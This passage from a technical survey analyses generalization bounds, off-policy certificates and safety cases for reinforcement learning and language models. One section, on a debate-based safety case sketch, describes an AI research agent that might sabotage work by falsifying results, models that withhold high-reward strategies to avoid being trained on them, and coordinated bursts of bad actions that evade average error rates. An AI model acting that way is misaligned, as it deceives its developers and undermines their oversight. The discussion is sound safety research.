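| Lotfi and colleagues | OpenWebText, over 9 billion tokens | GPT-2 | 12.09 | 15.62 |
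| Finzi and colleagues, typical values | The Pile | Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | about 5.5 | about 15.6 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | 200,000 calibration samples | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | 200,000 calibration samples | Gemma-2B, 2 billion parameters | 13.60 | 17.97 |

With only 32,000 calibration samples, the GPT-2 Small bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

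*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and bounds the performance of an optimized prompt. Under a uniform prior, a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 1,082 nats to encode, which adds a penalty of 74 percentage points to the bound with 1,000 examples. The paper therefore uses more informative priors.

### A bound for reinforcement learning on language models

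Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended compression bounds to models trained with a checking program, the setting where the trust-region bounds failed. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained a second copy of the original model to imitate the first, adjusting only 3,984 numbers and rounding each to one of five values. The second copy kept 84% to 97% of the first one's accuracy. Since the original Qwen model is fixed in advance, only the rounded numbers count towards the description.

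For m training prompts, 64 responses per prompt and a description of C bits, the main penalty is

(1 + 1/8) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ))/(2m)].

Scoring a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them adds 2.2 points at δ = 0.05. These formulas give the values in the last column below.

| Task | Training prompts | Description, bits | Total penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
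| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with the 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. Their guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy, so the bound shows that the whole training run improved the policy.

The bound assumes that the original model is independent of the training prompts. This is hard to check, since many of these problems come from public datasets and may have been in Qwen's pretraining data. A test on 4,096 new prompts would avoid this problem and have a penalty of only 1.9 points.

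### Does a small bound explain anything?

Dziugaite and Roy could also have obtained a tighter bound by testing on 10,000 held-out images, which adds only about 0.5 percentage points to the measured error. Generalization bounds like theirs are mainly meant to explain why networks generalize, and researchers disagree about whether they succeed.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, object to uniform convergence, the method behind most of these bounds. Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for all the networks in some set at once. In one experiment on MNIST with m training examples, they found that the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43) while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and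 raise the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that uniform convergence can fail completely. In their example, a few input dimensions determine the class and a very large number contain only noise. A simple linear classifier learns the right rule from the few dimensions, but it also picks up the noise in its training examples. This noise has a negligible effect on new data, so the classifier does well there. Reversing the noise in every training example, and keeping the rest, gives a dataset as typical as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to cover such datasets too, so the best possible bound on the gap between training and test error is close to 100%, even if it covers only classifiers with tiny test errors.

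The theorem also covers PAC-Bayes bounds, but it does not rule out success with explicit regularization or with a bound that limits errors in only one direction.

Nagarajan and Kolter add that a bound on a modified network does not fully explain why the original generalizes. In their example, deleting the noise weights from the trained classifier produces one with a good bound, but no uniform convergence bound can give a useful guarantee for the original classifier.

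*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies that the modified network can be a step in the proof. It splits the original network's generalization gap into the gap of a simpler substitute, the difference between the two networks' training errors, and the difference between their true errors. Uniform convergence is then needed only for the substitute's gap. In an example based on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information produces a suitable substitute, and the combined argument bounds the original network's error. Uniform convergence can therefore still be part of an explanation, though other arguments are needed to account for the differences.

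Bazinet and colleagues use a similar idea to bound the error of unmodified networks. They bound the error of a substitute network and add an upper limit on how often it disagrees with the original, measured on unlabeled images. With a compressed substitute, they certify an error of at most 3.45% for an MNIST network whose test error is 0.50%. For a CIFAR10 network, they certify at most 35.06%, compared with a test error of 5.84%. A bound based on the size of the weights gives 3.14 × 10⁸ percent for the same MNIST network.

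This answers the objection if the goal is a certificate, but it does less to explain generalization because the bound does not include the original network's complexity. The best results, 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR10, come from training the substitute on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, which is again close to ordinary testing.

A bound far above 100% could still be useful if it predicted which of several networks will generalize best, but the evidence that bounds can do this is mixed. Bazinet and colleagues cite a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues (2020), in which some measures based on the size of the weights were negatively correlated with generalization. Non-vacuous bounds can also rank networks poorly. Among Dziugaite and Roy's six networks, the one with the lowest bound (16.1%) tied for the highest test error (1.8%), and the one with the lowest test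 error (1.3%) had the second-highest bound (20.1%).

### Comparison with policy bounds

Generalization bounds and policy improvement bounds both became tighter when researchers replaced a worst-case assumption with a quantity specific to the problem. PAC-Bayes bounds use the KL divergence for a single network instead of a count of all possible networks. Similarly, Dai and Gluzman use the ergodicity coefficient, τ₁, instead of assuming that an agent never recovers from a changed action. But τ₁ is harder to calculate because it depends on the environment and on a policy that nobody has run, whereas Dziugaite and Roy could calculate their KL divergence from weights they already had.

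The penalties also look similar. With Pinsker's inequality, they are

PAC-Bayes: √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)]/(2(m−1))}

CPO: √(2 KL) × γε/(1−γ)².

The PAC-Bayes and CPO bounds both contain the square root of a KL divergence, between distributions over networks in PAC-Bayes and over actions in CPO. PAC-Bayes divides the divergence by the number of examples, so the bound can be non-vacuous even when the divergence is in the thousands. The CPO penalty does not depend on the number of examples and is multiplied by the square of the effective horizon, so a divergence of 0.01 is usually enough to make the bound vacuous.

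With 100 times as many images and the same KL divergence and training error, Dziugaite and Roy's bound would have fallen from 16.1% to about 3.6%. In practice, the KL divergence would probably grow with the number of images. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as m^0.4, where m is the number of training examples, and the KL divergence contains the square of that distance. More data still tightens the bound as long as the KL divergence grows more slowly than m.

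More data from the old policy makes the surrogate more accurate but does not reduce CPO's penalty. In the two-state example, CPO's bound allows a fall of 292.6 points even when its inputs are exact.

A generalization bound concerns sampling error under one fixed distribution. Training an image classifier does not change which images it receives, but a policy update changes which states the agent visits. The closest equivalent in supervised learning is a model that faces a different kind of data after training, which generalization bounds do not cover either. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantee fails for a different distribution of prompts unless labeled examples from it are available.

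The bound can certify an improvement because the prompts come from a fixed distribution and the trained model writes the responses being scored. The model is therefore evaluated on texts it is likely to produce, so the bound needs no penalty for drift. The same approach works for multi-turn tasks if the environment is deterministic or its randomness can be simulated independently of the policy. It requires running the new policy, which is easy when the policy answers mathematics problems but can be dangerous when it controls a chemical plant.

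## Certificates computed from rollouts

If an operator can run the new policy before relying on it, a useful guarantee takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the policy completes n independent episodes, each with a return between 0 and 100. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability 1−δ, its true return is at least the measured average minus

100 × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 100 × √(2.996/2,000) = 3.9 points. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses a two-sided version of the inequality, which gives a margin of 4.3 points.

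The formula doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of the update, so testing a humanoid robot takes no more episodes than testing an agent in a two-state environment. Episodes can stop after 1,000 steps, because at γ = 0.99 all later rewards add at most 0.004 points. In the two-state example where an update halves the return, 20 episodes give a margin of 27 points, which is enough to show that the new policy is worse.

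Certifying an improvement also requires measuring the old policy. With 1,000 episodes of each policy, the measured gain has to exceed a margin of 100 × √(ln 20/1,000) = 5.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes, so small gains are hard to confirm. Reducing it to 0.0126 points, the guaranteed gain in the earlier trust-region example, would take about 190 million episodes of each policy.

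Repeated testing widens the margin less than one might expect. If an operator tests each of 1,000 successive policies and wants all 1,000 lower limits to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1,000/δ), and the margin rises from 3.9 to 7.0 points. The tests still take a million episodes in total.

The main drawback is that the new policy has to run before anyone knows whether it is good. In the two-state example, 1,000 test episodes would lose about 50,000 points compared with the old policy. Running the test in a simulator avoids this loss, but the certificate then covers only the simulator.

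### Reweighting old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from episodes that another policy produced. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) pairs this estimate with a lower confidence limit, so an operator can reject a bad policy without running it.

The method multiplies the return of each episode collected with the old policy by an importance weight, the product of PPO's probability ratios (new policy over old) for all the actions in the episode. If the old policy has a nonzero chance of taking any action the new one can take, the expected weighted return equals the new policy's expected return.

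This can reveal damage that the surrogate misses. In the two-state example, the old data contain no exits, so the sampled surrogate shows no loss. A refinement of the method weights each reward only by the actions before it. Staying for t steps has probability 0.99005^t under the new policy, so the weighted return is

1 + 0.99 × 0.99005 + (0.99 × 0.99005)² + … = 50.4,

which is exactly the true return.

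Reweighting treats the missing exits as if they led to zero reward. If rewards are never negative, this can only make the estimate too low, which is safe. The same error underestimates costs, which is dangerous. If the bad state costs 1 per step, the estimated cost is 0 while the true cost is 49.6. Estimating the time spent safely and subtracting it from 100 fixes this.

The companion paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, uses the estimate in an algorithm that chooses one candidate policy with a fifth of the data, tests it on the rest, and returns either the candidate or "No Solution Found". It splits the data because testing two policies on the same data can double the chance of approving a bad one. To avoid overfitting, one version of the search considers only mixtures of the old policy with a new one, as conservative policy iteration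 does.

The safety test cuts every weighted return X down to a ceiling c. This can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the result is still valid:

average of min(X, c) − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)).

V is the variance of the truncated values. The formula also works for fresh episodes, where all weights are 1. If 1,000 returns have a standard deviation of 10, the margin is 1.7 points, compared with 3.9 under Hoeffding's inequality.

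### Why the weights fail over long episodes

Suppose an update to the earlier robot, which has Gaussian noise in its torque, reaches TRPO's usual KL limit of 0.01 in every state. Over T steps, the logarithm of the weight has a mean of −0.01T and a variance of 0.02T.

After 100 steps, the median weight is 0.37, and 1,000 episodes are about as informative as 135 collected with the new policy. After 1,000 steps, the median weight is 0.000045. The expected weight is still 1, but half of it comes from episodes with weights above 22,000, which the old policy produces about four times in a million. A dataset of 1,000 episodes will almost certainly contain none of them.

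Suppose every episode earns the maximum return of 100 and 800 episodes remain for the safety test. With the best choice of c, the formula typically guarantees a return of about 67 when episodes last 100 steps, but only about 0.2 when they last 1,000 steps. Running the new policy for 800 episodes would guarantee 95.7 in either case.

Other inequalities also depend on these weights. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that such confidence limits depend on either the largest weight or the average squared weight. For Gaussian policies, the largest weight may be infinite, which rules out Hoeffding's inequality, so *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses a version of Cantelli's inequality instead.

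Approximate methods need less data. Thomas and colleagues compared their guaranteed limit with a t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, and the bootstrap, which estimates the spread of the average by resampling the data. They used artificial data with occasional very large values, like those that importance weights produce. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the guaranteed limit was never wrong, although it was allowed to be wrong up to 5% of the time. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%, so it wasted much less data, but that rate isn't guaranteed. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), bootstrapping can reduce the data needed tenfold.

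The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit on the error probability after k iterations from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the limit reaches 100% after 20 iterations. The approach also assumes that the environment still behaves as it did when the old policy collected the data.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) avoids importance weights. It bounds a policy's return by the lowest and highest returns among all value functions that fit the observed rewards and transitions. To make this practical, it searches only a class of smooth functions, so the bounds are guaranteed only if the true value function is in that class.

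### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

In 2019, Laroche and colleagues introduced safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, which restricts the new policy instead of reweighting the data. It counts how often the old policy, called the baseline, took each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must keep the baseline's probability for that action, and it can change only the others. In the two-state example, the exit never appears in the data, so SPIBB would leave its probability at zero.

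This works without a trust region because of the performance difference identity. In a state where the new policy copies the old one, the new policy's average advantage over the old is exactly zero, so the state cannot contribute to a loss, however often the new policy visits it. The certificate therefore does not depend on the unknown worst state that made CPO's penalty impossible to compute.

The remaining risk comes from errors in the estimated advantages of the changed actions. A simple version of the method makes one round of changes, each to an action whose estimated advantage is positive. If no estimate is more than 0.1 points too high, the return can fall by at most 0.1 × 100 = 10 points. But by Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the average return after a single action to within 0.1 takes about 1.5 million visits. The method also needs states that recur. A walking robot almost never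 returns to exactly the same state, so counting only exact repeats would make the new policy copy the baseline everywhere.

A later extension, *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), adds safety constraints, but still only for environments with finitely many states. Much of the newer work on learning from fixed data is "pessimistic": it lowers the estimated value of actions with little data instead of forbidding changes to them. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys these guarantees and finds that they depend on coverage, a measure of how well the data represent the states and actions the new policy would visit. Poor coverage can make a guarantee vacuous even in a simple environment. If the data miss something the new policy needs, more of the same data cannot guarantee improvement without further assumptions. In such cases, Steier advises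 collecting more data before deploying the policy.

### Certifying a prediction of the return

Several recent certificates apply PAC-Bayes bounds to data from the trained policy. Tasdighi and colleagues trained policies for five simulated robots with an existing algorithm, REDQ. They froze each policy, ran it for 100 episodes to compute a bound, and ran it for another 100 to check the bound.

The certificate covers the average squared error of a second neural network, not the return itself. This network predicts the discounted return from the robot's current state. A low certified error means the predictions are accurate, and a policy that reliably performs badly could also have a low error.

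The prior matters a lot with so few episodes. The researchers tried a prior that uses no data, a prior trained on half of the episodes, and a recursive method that splits the episodes into six groups of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50. In the recursive method, each group's network serves as the prior for the next, and each new bound includes half of the previous one. The table shows averages over five fully trained policies per robot, with errors normalized by the highest return observed.

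| Robot | Test error, six groups | Bound, no data in prior | Bound, one split | Bound, six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.041 | 0.115 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.039 | 0.115 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Hopper | 0.054 | 0.188 | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| Humanoid | 0.089 | 0.247 | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| Walker2d | 0.046 | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The six-group bounds are 1.6 to 2.8 times the test error. Tasdighi and colleagues conclude that deeper recursion generally gives the tightest bounds, but their detailed results for fully trained policies do not support this. A single split gives a lower average bound on three robots and almost the same bound on the other two. For early policies on the hopper, which has an unstable gait, recursion can give much worse bounds, including a six-group bound of 2.85 for a test error of 0.155.

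The bounds also assume independent samples. The researchers keep only every third or fifth state of an episode, but this leaves most of the dependence in place. At γ = 0.99, the return from one state equals the next five discounted rewards plus about 0.95 times the return five steps later, so neighboring samples have nearly the same return. The bounds may still predict test errors well, but the stated confidence level does not follow from the theorem.

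The same 100 episodes could certify the return itself. With each episode treated as one sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 points on the scale from 0 to 100, at 97.5% confidence.

### A certificate that guides training

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) bounds the return and uses the bound during training. Its algorithm, PB-SAC, maintains a probability distribution Q over policies. Every 20,000 steps, it collects 100 new rollouts of 500 steps each, adjusts Q to raise the guaranteed return, and computes a certificate for the average return of policies drawn at random from Q.

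For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is

√{(1−γ^(2H))/(T(1−γ²)) × M × [KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)]},

where T is the number of rollouts, H their length and P the prior. M is based on the environment's mixing time. If one step is enough for the environment to forget its past, the return is a sum of 500 nearly independent rewards and varies little between rollouts. The larger M is, the less each additional step reveals.

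With their settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives the following penalties, compared with a largest possible return of 99.3. These figures are calculated as if all 100 rollouts counted towards the bound. The algorithm sets some aside for adjusting Q, so the actual penalties are larger.

| KL(Q‖P) | M = 4 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.2 | 79.7 |
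| 100 | 14.4 | 71.8 | 227 |

Most of these values are informative, a large improvement over the trust-region bounds. For a single fixed policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 10.7 points from the same rollouts at the same confidence. This is tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound whenever M is above about 85, even if the KL divergence is zero. But the PAC-Bayes bound holds for every Q at once, so the algorithm can search for the distribution with the best guarantee.

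M is the hardest input to determine. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how long rewards along a rollout remain correlated, and keep the largest estimate so far. Keeping the largest is sensible, but the theorem requires a value that covers the state whose influence takes longest to fade, and the rollouts may not include that state. For example, if a robot has not yet fallen, the data don't show how long it would stay on the ground. Their robustness test used fixed values from 1 to 1,000, although M can't be below 4, because its definition multiplies a whole number of steps by a factor of at least 4. Setting M to 1 gives a penalty half as large as the smallest valid one.

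A safe value of M can be set without estimating it. Each rollout starts afresh, so after 500 steps the data no longer depend on any earlier state, and M is at most 4 × 500 = 2,000. With M at 2,000, the penalty is 51.6 points at a KL divergence of zero and stays below the full range up to a divergence of about 7.

The prior also moves towards the current Q during training. Each certificate can still be valid, because the algorithm collects new rollouts for it and the prior depends only on earlier ones. A run of a million steps produces about 50 certificates, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. For all 50 to hold at once with 90% confidence, δ has to fall to 0.002, which raises the penalty at zero KL divergence by 57%.

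The importance weights cause a more serious problem. The rollouts come from the policy at the center of Q, so the algorithm must reweight them for the other policies. The proof assumes that changing one step of a rollout changes its weighted return by no more than one reward, which is at most 1 point. But one changed action can alter the weight of the whole rollout. If the weight of a rollout with a return of 60 drops from 1 to 0.5, the weighted return falls by 30 points. The assumption is reasonable only if all the policies in Q behave almost identically on the rollouts.

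The implementation also rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, which makes the estimate a weighted average of the returns in the data. Zitouni and colleagues argue that this makes the certificate more cautious, but it does not always do so. In the two-state example, every old episode returns 100, so the rescaled estimate for the new policy would be 100 instead of 50.4.

In experiments on four simulated robots, the guaranteed return rose as the policies improved, and PB-SAC performed about as well as the algorithm it extends. These results support using the bound as a training signal, but they don't settle whether the certificates hold at the stated confidence.

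### Certificates for language models

The bounds of Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, certify a compressed language model's accuracy to within 6 to 11 points. This result depends on compression. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a large model with limited computing resources, trains small matrices whose product is added to the fixed weights. For the 4-billion-parameter model, even the smallest LoRA updates gave vacuous bounds. The LoRA models used to train the compressed ones had descriptions 14,796 times as long on average. At that ratio, the penalty for mathematics would be about 1,050 percentage points.

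A test on new prompts has a small penalty without compression, and the prompts can come from another subject. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four models on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the original model's measured accuracy. The model trained on mathematics gained the most on general knowledge, where its guarantee was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. The model trained on database queries did worst in mathematics, where its guarantee was 4 points below the original model's accuracy.

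The table compares the certificates. All of them also assume that the environment, or the source of prompts, stays the same.

| Certificate | What it covers | Runs the new policy first? | Main premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | Return of one fixed policy | Yes | Independent episodes |
| Thomas and colleagues | Return of one fixed policy | No | Known probabilities of past actions; enough overlap to be useful |
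| Laroche and colleagues | Loss relative to the baseline | No | Few states; many samples of every changed action |
| Tasdighi and colleagues | Error of a return predictor | Yes | Independent samples within an episode |
| Zitouni and colleagues | Average return of randomly drawn policies | Yes, or policies close to it | Valid mixing time; nearly constant weights |
| Zhu and colleagues, training prompts | Accuracy of the compressed model | Yes | Original model independent of the prompts |
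| Zhu and colleagues, new prompts | Accuracy of one fixed model | Yes | Model chosen independently of the prompts |

For a policy that is finished and safe to run, the simplest test is hard to improve on. The more elaborate certificates are worth their extra assumptions when running the policy is dangerous, when no data can be set aside for a test, or when the guarantee has to serve as the training objective.

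### How many episodes rule out a rare failure

An average return says little about rare disasters. If a policy fails with probability p per episode, it gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

1,000 episodes without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If one episode fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.47%.

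Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million episodes takes 3 million episodes without a failure. At one hour per episode, that is about 340 years of operation. A fleet of 1,000 machines could finish in four months if the machines and their surroundings are similar enough to count as the same test.

Tests detect large increases in the failure rate more easily than small ones. In the earlier chemical plant example, an update within the usual trust region could raise the failure rate from one in a million to 76%, and three episodes would reveal this with about 99% probability. An increase to 0.16% would take about 1,900 episodes to reveal with 95% probability. In both cases, the test detects the increase only when a failure occurs, so it has to be run in a simulator or with some other protection. Each new update requires a new test, because the earlier episodes came from a different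 policy.

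## What a loose guarantee can do in a safety argument

A bound limits only one of the many numbers that a decision to use a system depends on. Safety engineers connect the bound to the decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Several AI companies have now committed to writing safety cases or similar documents.

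Evidence supports a claim only once someone explains why it should. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. It also marks "defeaters", possibilities that would break a link if they were true. Feakins and colleagues criticize an earlier AI safety case for claiming that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and citing evidence without an argument linking it to the claim.

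For a robot trained with CPO, the claim might be that its expected discounted cost is below 10. The evidence is a training log with an estimated cost of 5 and an average KL divergence of 0.01. The argument that is supposed to connect the evidence to the claim is CPO's Proposition 2.

### A certificate for one update or for a whole run

Proposition 2 does not establish the claim. With ε_C at 0.5, it limits the cost to 705, but the cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the argument fails even if every number in the log is exact. A reviewer can test any bound by replacing it with the known range of the quantity and checking whether any conclusion changes. Adding more vacuous bounds doesn't help, because together they establish only the lowest of their limits, which is still outside the range.

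A bound that is informative for one update can become vacuous over a training run. Suppose returns span 100 points and a theorem limits the loss from each update to 0.5 points. After 200 updates, the permitted losses add up to the whole range. CPO's cost bound doesn't accumulate this way, because it limits the new policy's cost directly and starts from a new estimate of the old policy's cost at every update. The safety case then depends on all those estimates being accurate.

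### Scaling a limit to a longer task

A bound that is too loose to be numerically meaningful can still help a designer. It identifies a quantity to limit, the change in action probabilities, and suggests how to adjust that limit for a longer horizon. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one of many steps. By that standard, a safety case should include the reasons for choosing a KL limit as well as experiments showing that the limit works.

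But the scaling that a bound suggests can be as loose as the bound itself. Suppose a team uses a KL limit of 10⁻⁴ per token for responses of 4,096 tokens, and now wants responses of 16,384. The penalty in the quadratic bound is proportional to T² times the KL divergence per token, so the team would need a limit 16 times smaller to keep the penalty constant. The elementary trajectory limit depends on the total KL divergence, which is T times the divergence per token, so a per-token limit 4 times smaller is enough to keep it constant.

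The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which an update adds a small chance of a fatal mistake at every token. The old model always answers correctly, so its return is 1.

| Rule for the longer responses | KL limit per token | Loss in the example | Largest loss under the elementary limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old limit | 10⁻⁴ | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Keep the total KL constant | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.34 | 0.45 |
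| Keep the quadratic penalty constant | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 | 0.23 |

With 4,096 tokens, the two losses were also 0.34 and 0.45. Dividing the limit by 4 is therefore enough to keep the worst-case loss about the same. Dividing it by 16 makes sense only for a team that wants to certify improvements, which requires the TV at each token to shrink in proportion to 1/T. Most safety cases need to bound losses, and the quadratic bound's scaling is too strict for that purpose.

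### Making small steps true by construction

All of these bounds approach zero as the new policy approaches the old one, so a small enough update is safe. This helps only if someone shows that the actual update is small enough in every state that matters.

One way to keep the new policy close to the old one in every state is to enforce the bound while the machine runs. Before each action, a program computes both policies' action probabilities in the current state. If the total variation distance (TV) between them is at most α, the machine follows the new policy, and otherwise it follows the old one. The combined policy differs from the old one by at most α in every state, including states that were never sampled. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the elementary trajectory limit rules out a fall of more than 9.1 points.

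This certificate requires no advantage estimates or test episodes. It also remains valid after any number of updates, provided the program always compares the new policy with the same trusted one. But the limit applies to gains as well, so the return can't rise by more than 9.1 points either. For a language model that writes 4,096 tokens, keeping the change in accuracy below about 4 percentage points requires an α of 10⁻⁵, which allows so little learning that few developers would accept it.

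### Asymptotic guarantees in the debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues build a safety case around a different limiting argument. Under what they call an asymptotic guarantee, a system that performs well enough in training is approximately aligned with what its developers intended. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by falsifying results.

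Developers would train the agent through debate. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one AI system breaks an answer into smaller claims, another assigns a probability to each, and a simulated human judge helps determine the rewards. The rules are meant to make honesty the best strategy for both. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has approximately reached the game's equilibrium, where neither system can gain much by changing its policy.
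2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, once the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

These claims need several premises that the guarantee doesn't supply. The models must not hold back high-reward strategies, which they might do to stop training from reinforcing those strategies. Buhl and colleagues call evidence against this an exploration guarantee, and say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. A debater must not be able to win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. Human judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough, and the setting must be low-stakes, so that a few errors do little harm.

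Some of the theory also applies only to simpler cases. The evidence that training can reach the equilibrium in a realistic time comes from games small enough to write out as a table, and Buhl and colleagues note that their own game is not. The theorems for environments with a few states have the same limitation when the policy is a neural network. In two places the sketch leaves the box for evidence empty, once because the claim is "mostly a hunch". An empty box lets readers see that evidence is missing, which is harder to notice in a paragraph that moves from a theorem to an algorithm.

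An asymptotic guarantee can remain vacuous over many decisions. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss that grows as ρk√T if the training objective is perfect. The loss can never exceed ρT, so if we take the unstated constant to be 1, the bound is informative only when T exceeds k². With k = 100, that means more than 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the bound is 10% of the largest possible loss. Errors in the training objective add a term that grows in proportion to T, so this term never shrinks as a share of the largest possible loss.

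The fourth claim depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. Suppose sabotage takes 10 bad actions in a run of 1,000, and the agent's error rate is 0.1%. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains 10 or more. But an agent with the same error rate could take 10 bad actions in 10% of runs and none in the rest. To ensure that at most one run in a million contains 10 or more errors, however they are distributed, the error rate would have to be 10⁻⁸.

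Buhl and colleagues worry about coordinated errors. Their design resets the data center after every run so that errors can't build up across runs. Retraining quickly enough during a run might also interrupt a burst of bad actions, but we can't tell from an average error rate whether it would. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they expect the low-stakes premise to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They present the sketch mainly as a way to identify missing research.

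### Watching a premise

Developers can sometimes monitor a premise they can't prove. KL divergence is convenient to monitor because a program can compute it from the two policies' probabilities, even for an action neither policy has taken.

In the earlier chemical plant example, the update makes a fatal mistake at one valve, where the KL divergence is 10, but the average divergence is only 0.01. Every episode passes that valve, so a monitor that records the largest divergence as well as the average would flag the update from a single episode of the old policy, before anyone runs the new one.

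The same monitor can miss other dangers. In the two-state example where an update halves the return, KL(old‖new) is 0.01 in the good state, which wouldn't stand out. A monitor also can't check states that are missing from the old data. So an alarm can disprove a premise, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove it. The same limitation applies to the acceptance rate in *Trust Region Masking*.

### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

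Some researchers want guarantees to play a much larger part. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification states what counts as safe, and a verifier provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification within the model. The guarantee can also be a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

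A trust-region bound nearly fits this definition. Its world model is the set of all environments with a given discount factor and range of rewards. That model is hard to get wrong, but it includes environments far worse than the real one, which is a large part of why the bound is loose. In the example where the agent could recover from a bad state, knowing how quickly it recovers changed the bound from one that permitted a loss to one that guaranteed a gain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks developers to supply this kind of knowledge. The model should cover all effects relevant to the specification, and overestimate them where feasible, but it can leave out the rest.

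The approach is most attractive for rare failures. Suppose the plant has an interlock, a simple device that keeps the valve shut while the pressure is high. Engineers could use a model of the valve and the pressure sensor to prove that the interlock works. The proof would hold for every policy, however far an update moved the controller. Testing would take about 3 million episodes to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

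Proofs are also getting easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, because a model can keep trying until a small, verified program accepts its proof. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code. The hard part then becomes the specification, since a proof of the wrong property doesn't help, however carefully a program checks it.

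The main argument against relying on such guarantees is that people must supply the world model, and no proof can show that it matches the world. Suppose a verifier proves that, within the model, the probability of a disaster is at most one in a million, and engineers think there is up to a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall probability of a disaster is then at most 0.01 + 0.000001, or about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly change that. Enlarging the model to cover more possibilities makes an omission less likely but loosens the guarantee, as it did for the trust-region bounds.

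How serious this is depends on the system. Engineers know a great deal about valves and pressure sensors, but for a chatbot the relevant part of the world includes the people it talks to, and a specification would have to define harm to them. Feakins and colleagues also expect a safety case to cover a system from the start of development until it goes out of service, and a proof at the time of release would leave out much of that.

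### An exact guarantee of a narrow property

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported on using AI to write formal proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes how the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Such proofs have historically taken experts years.

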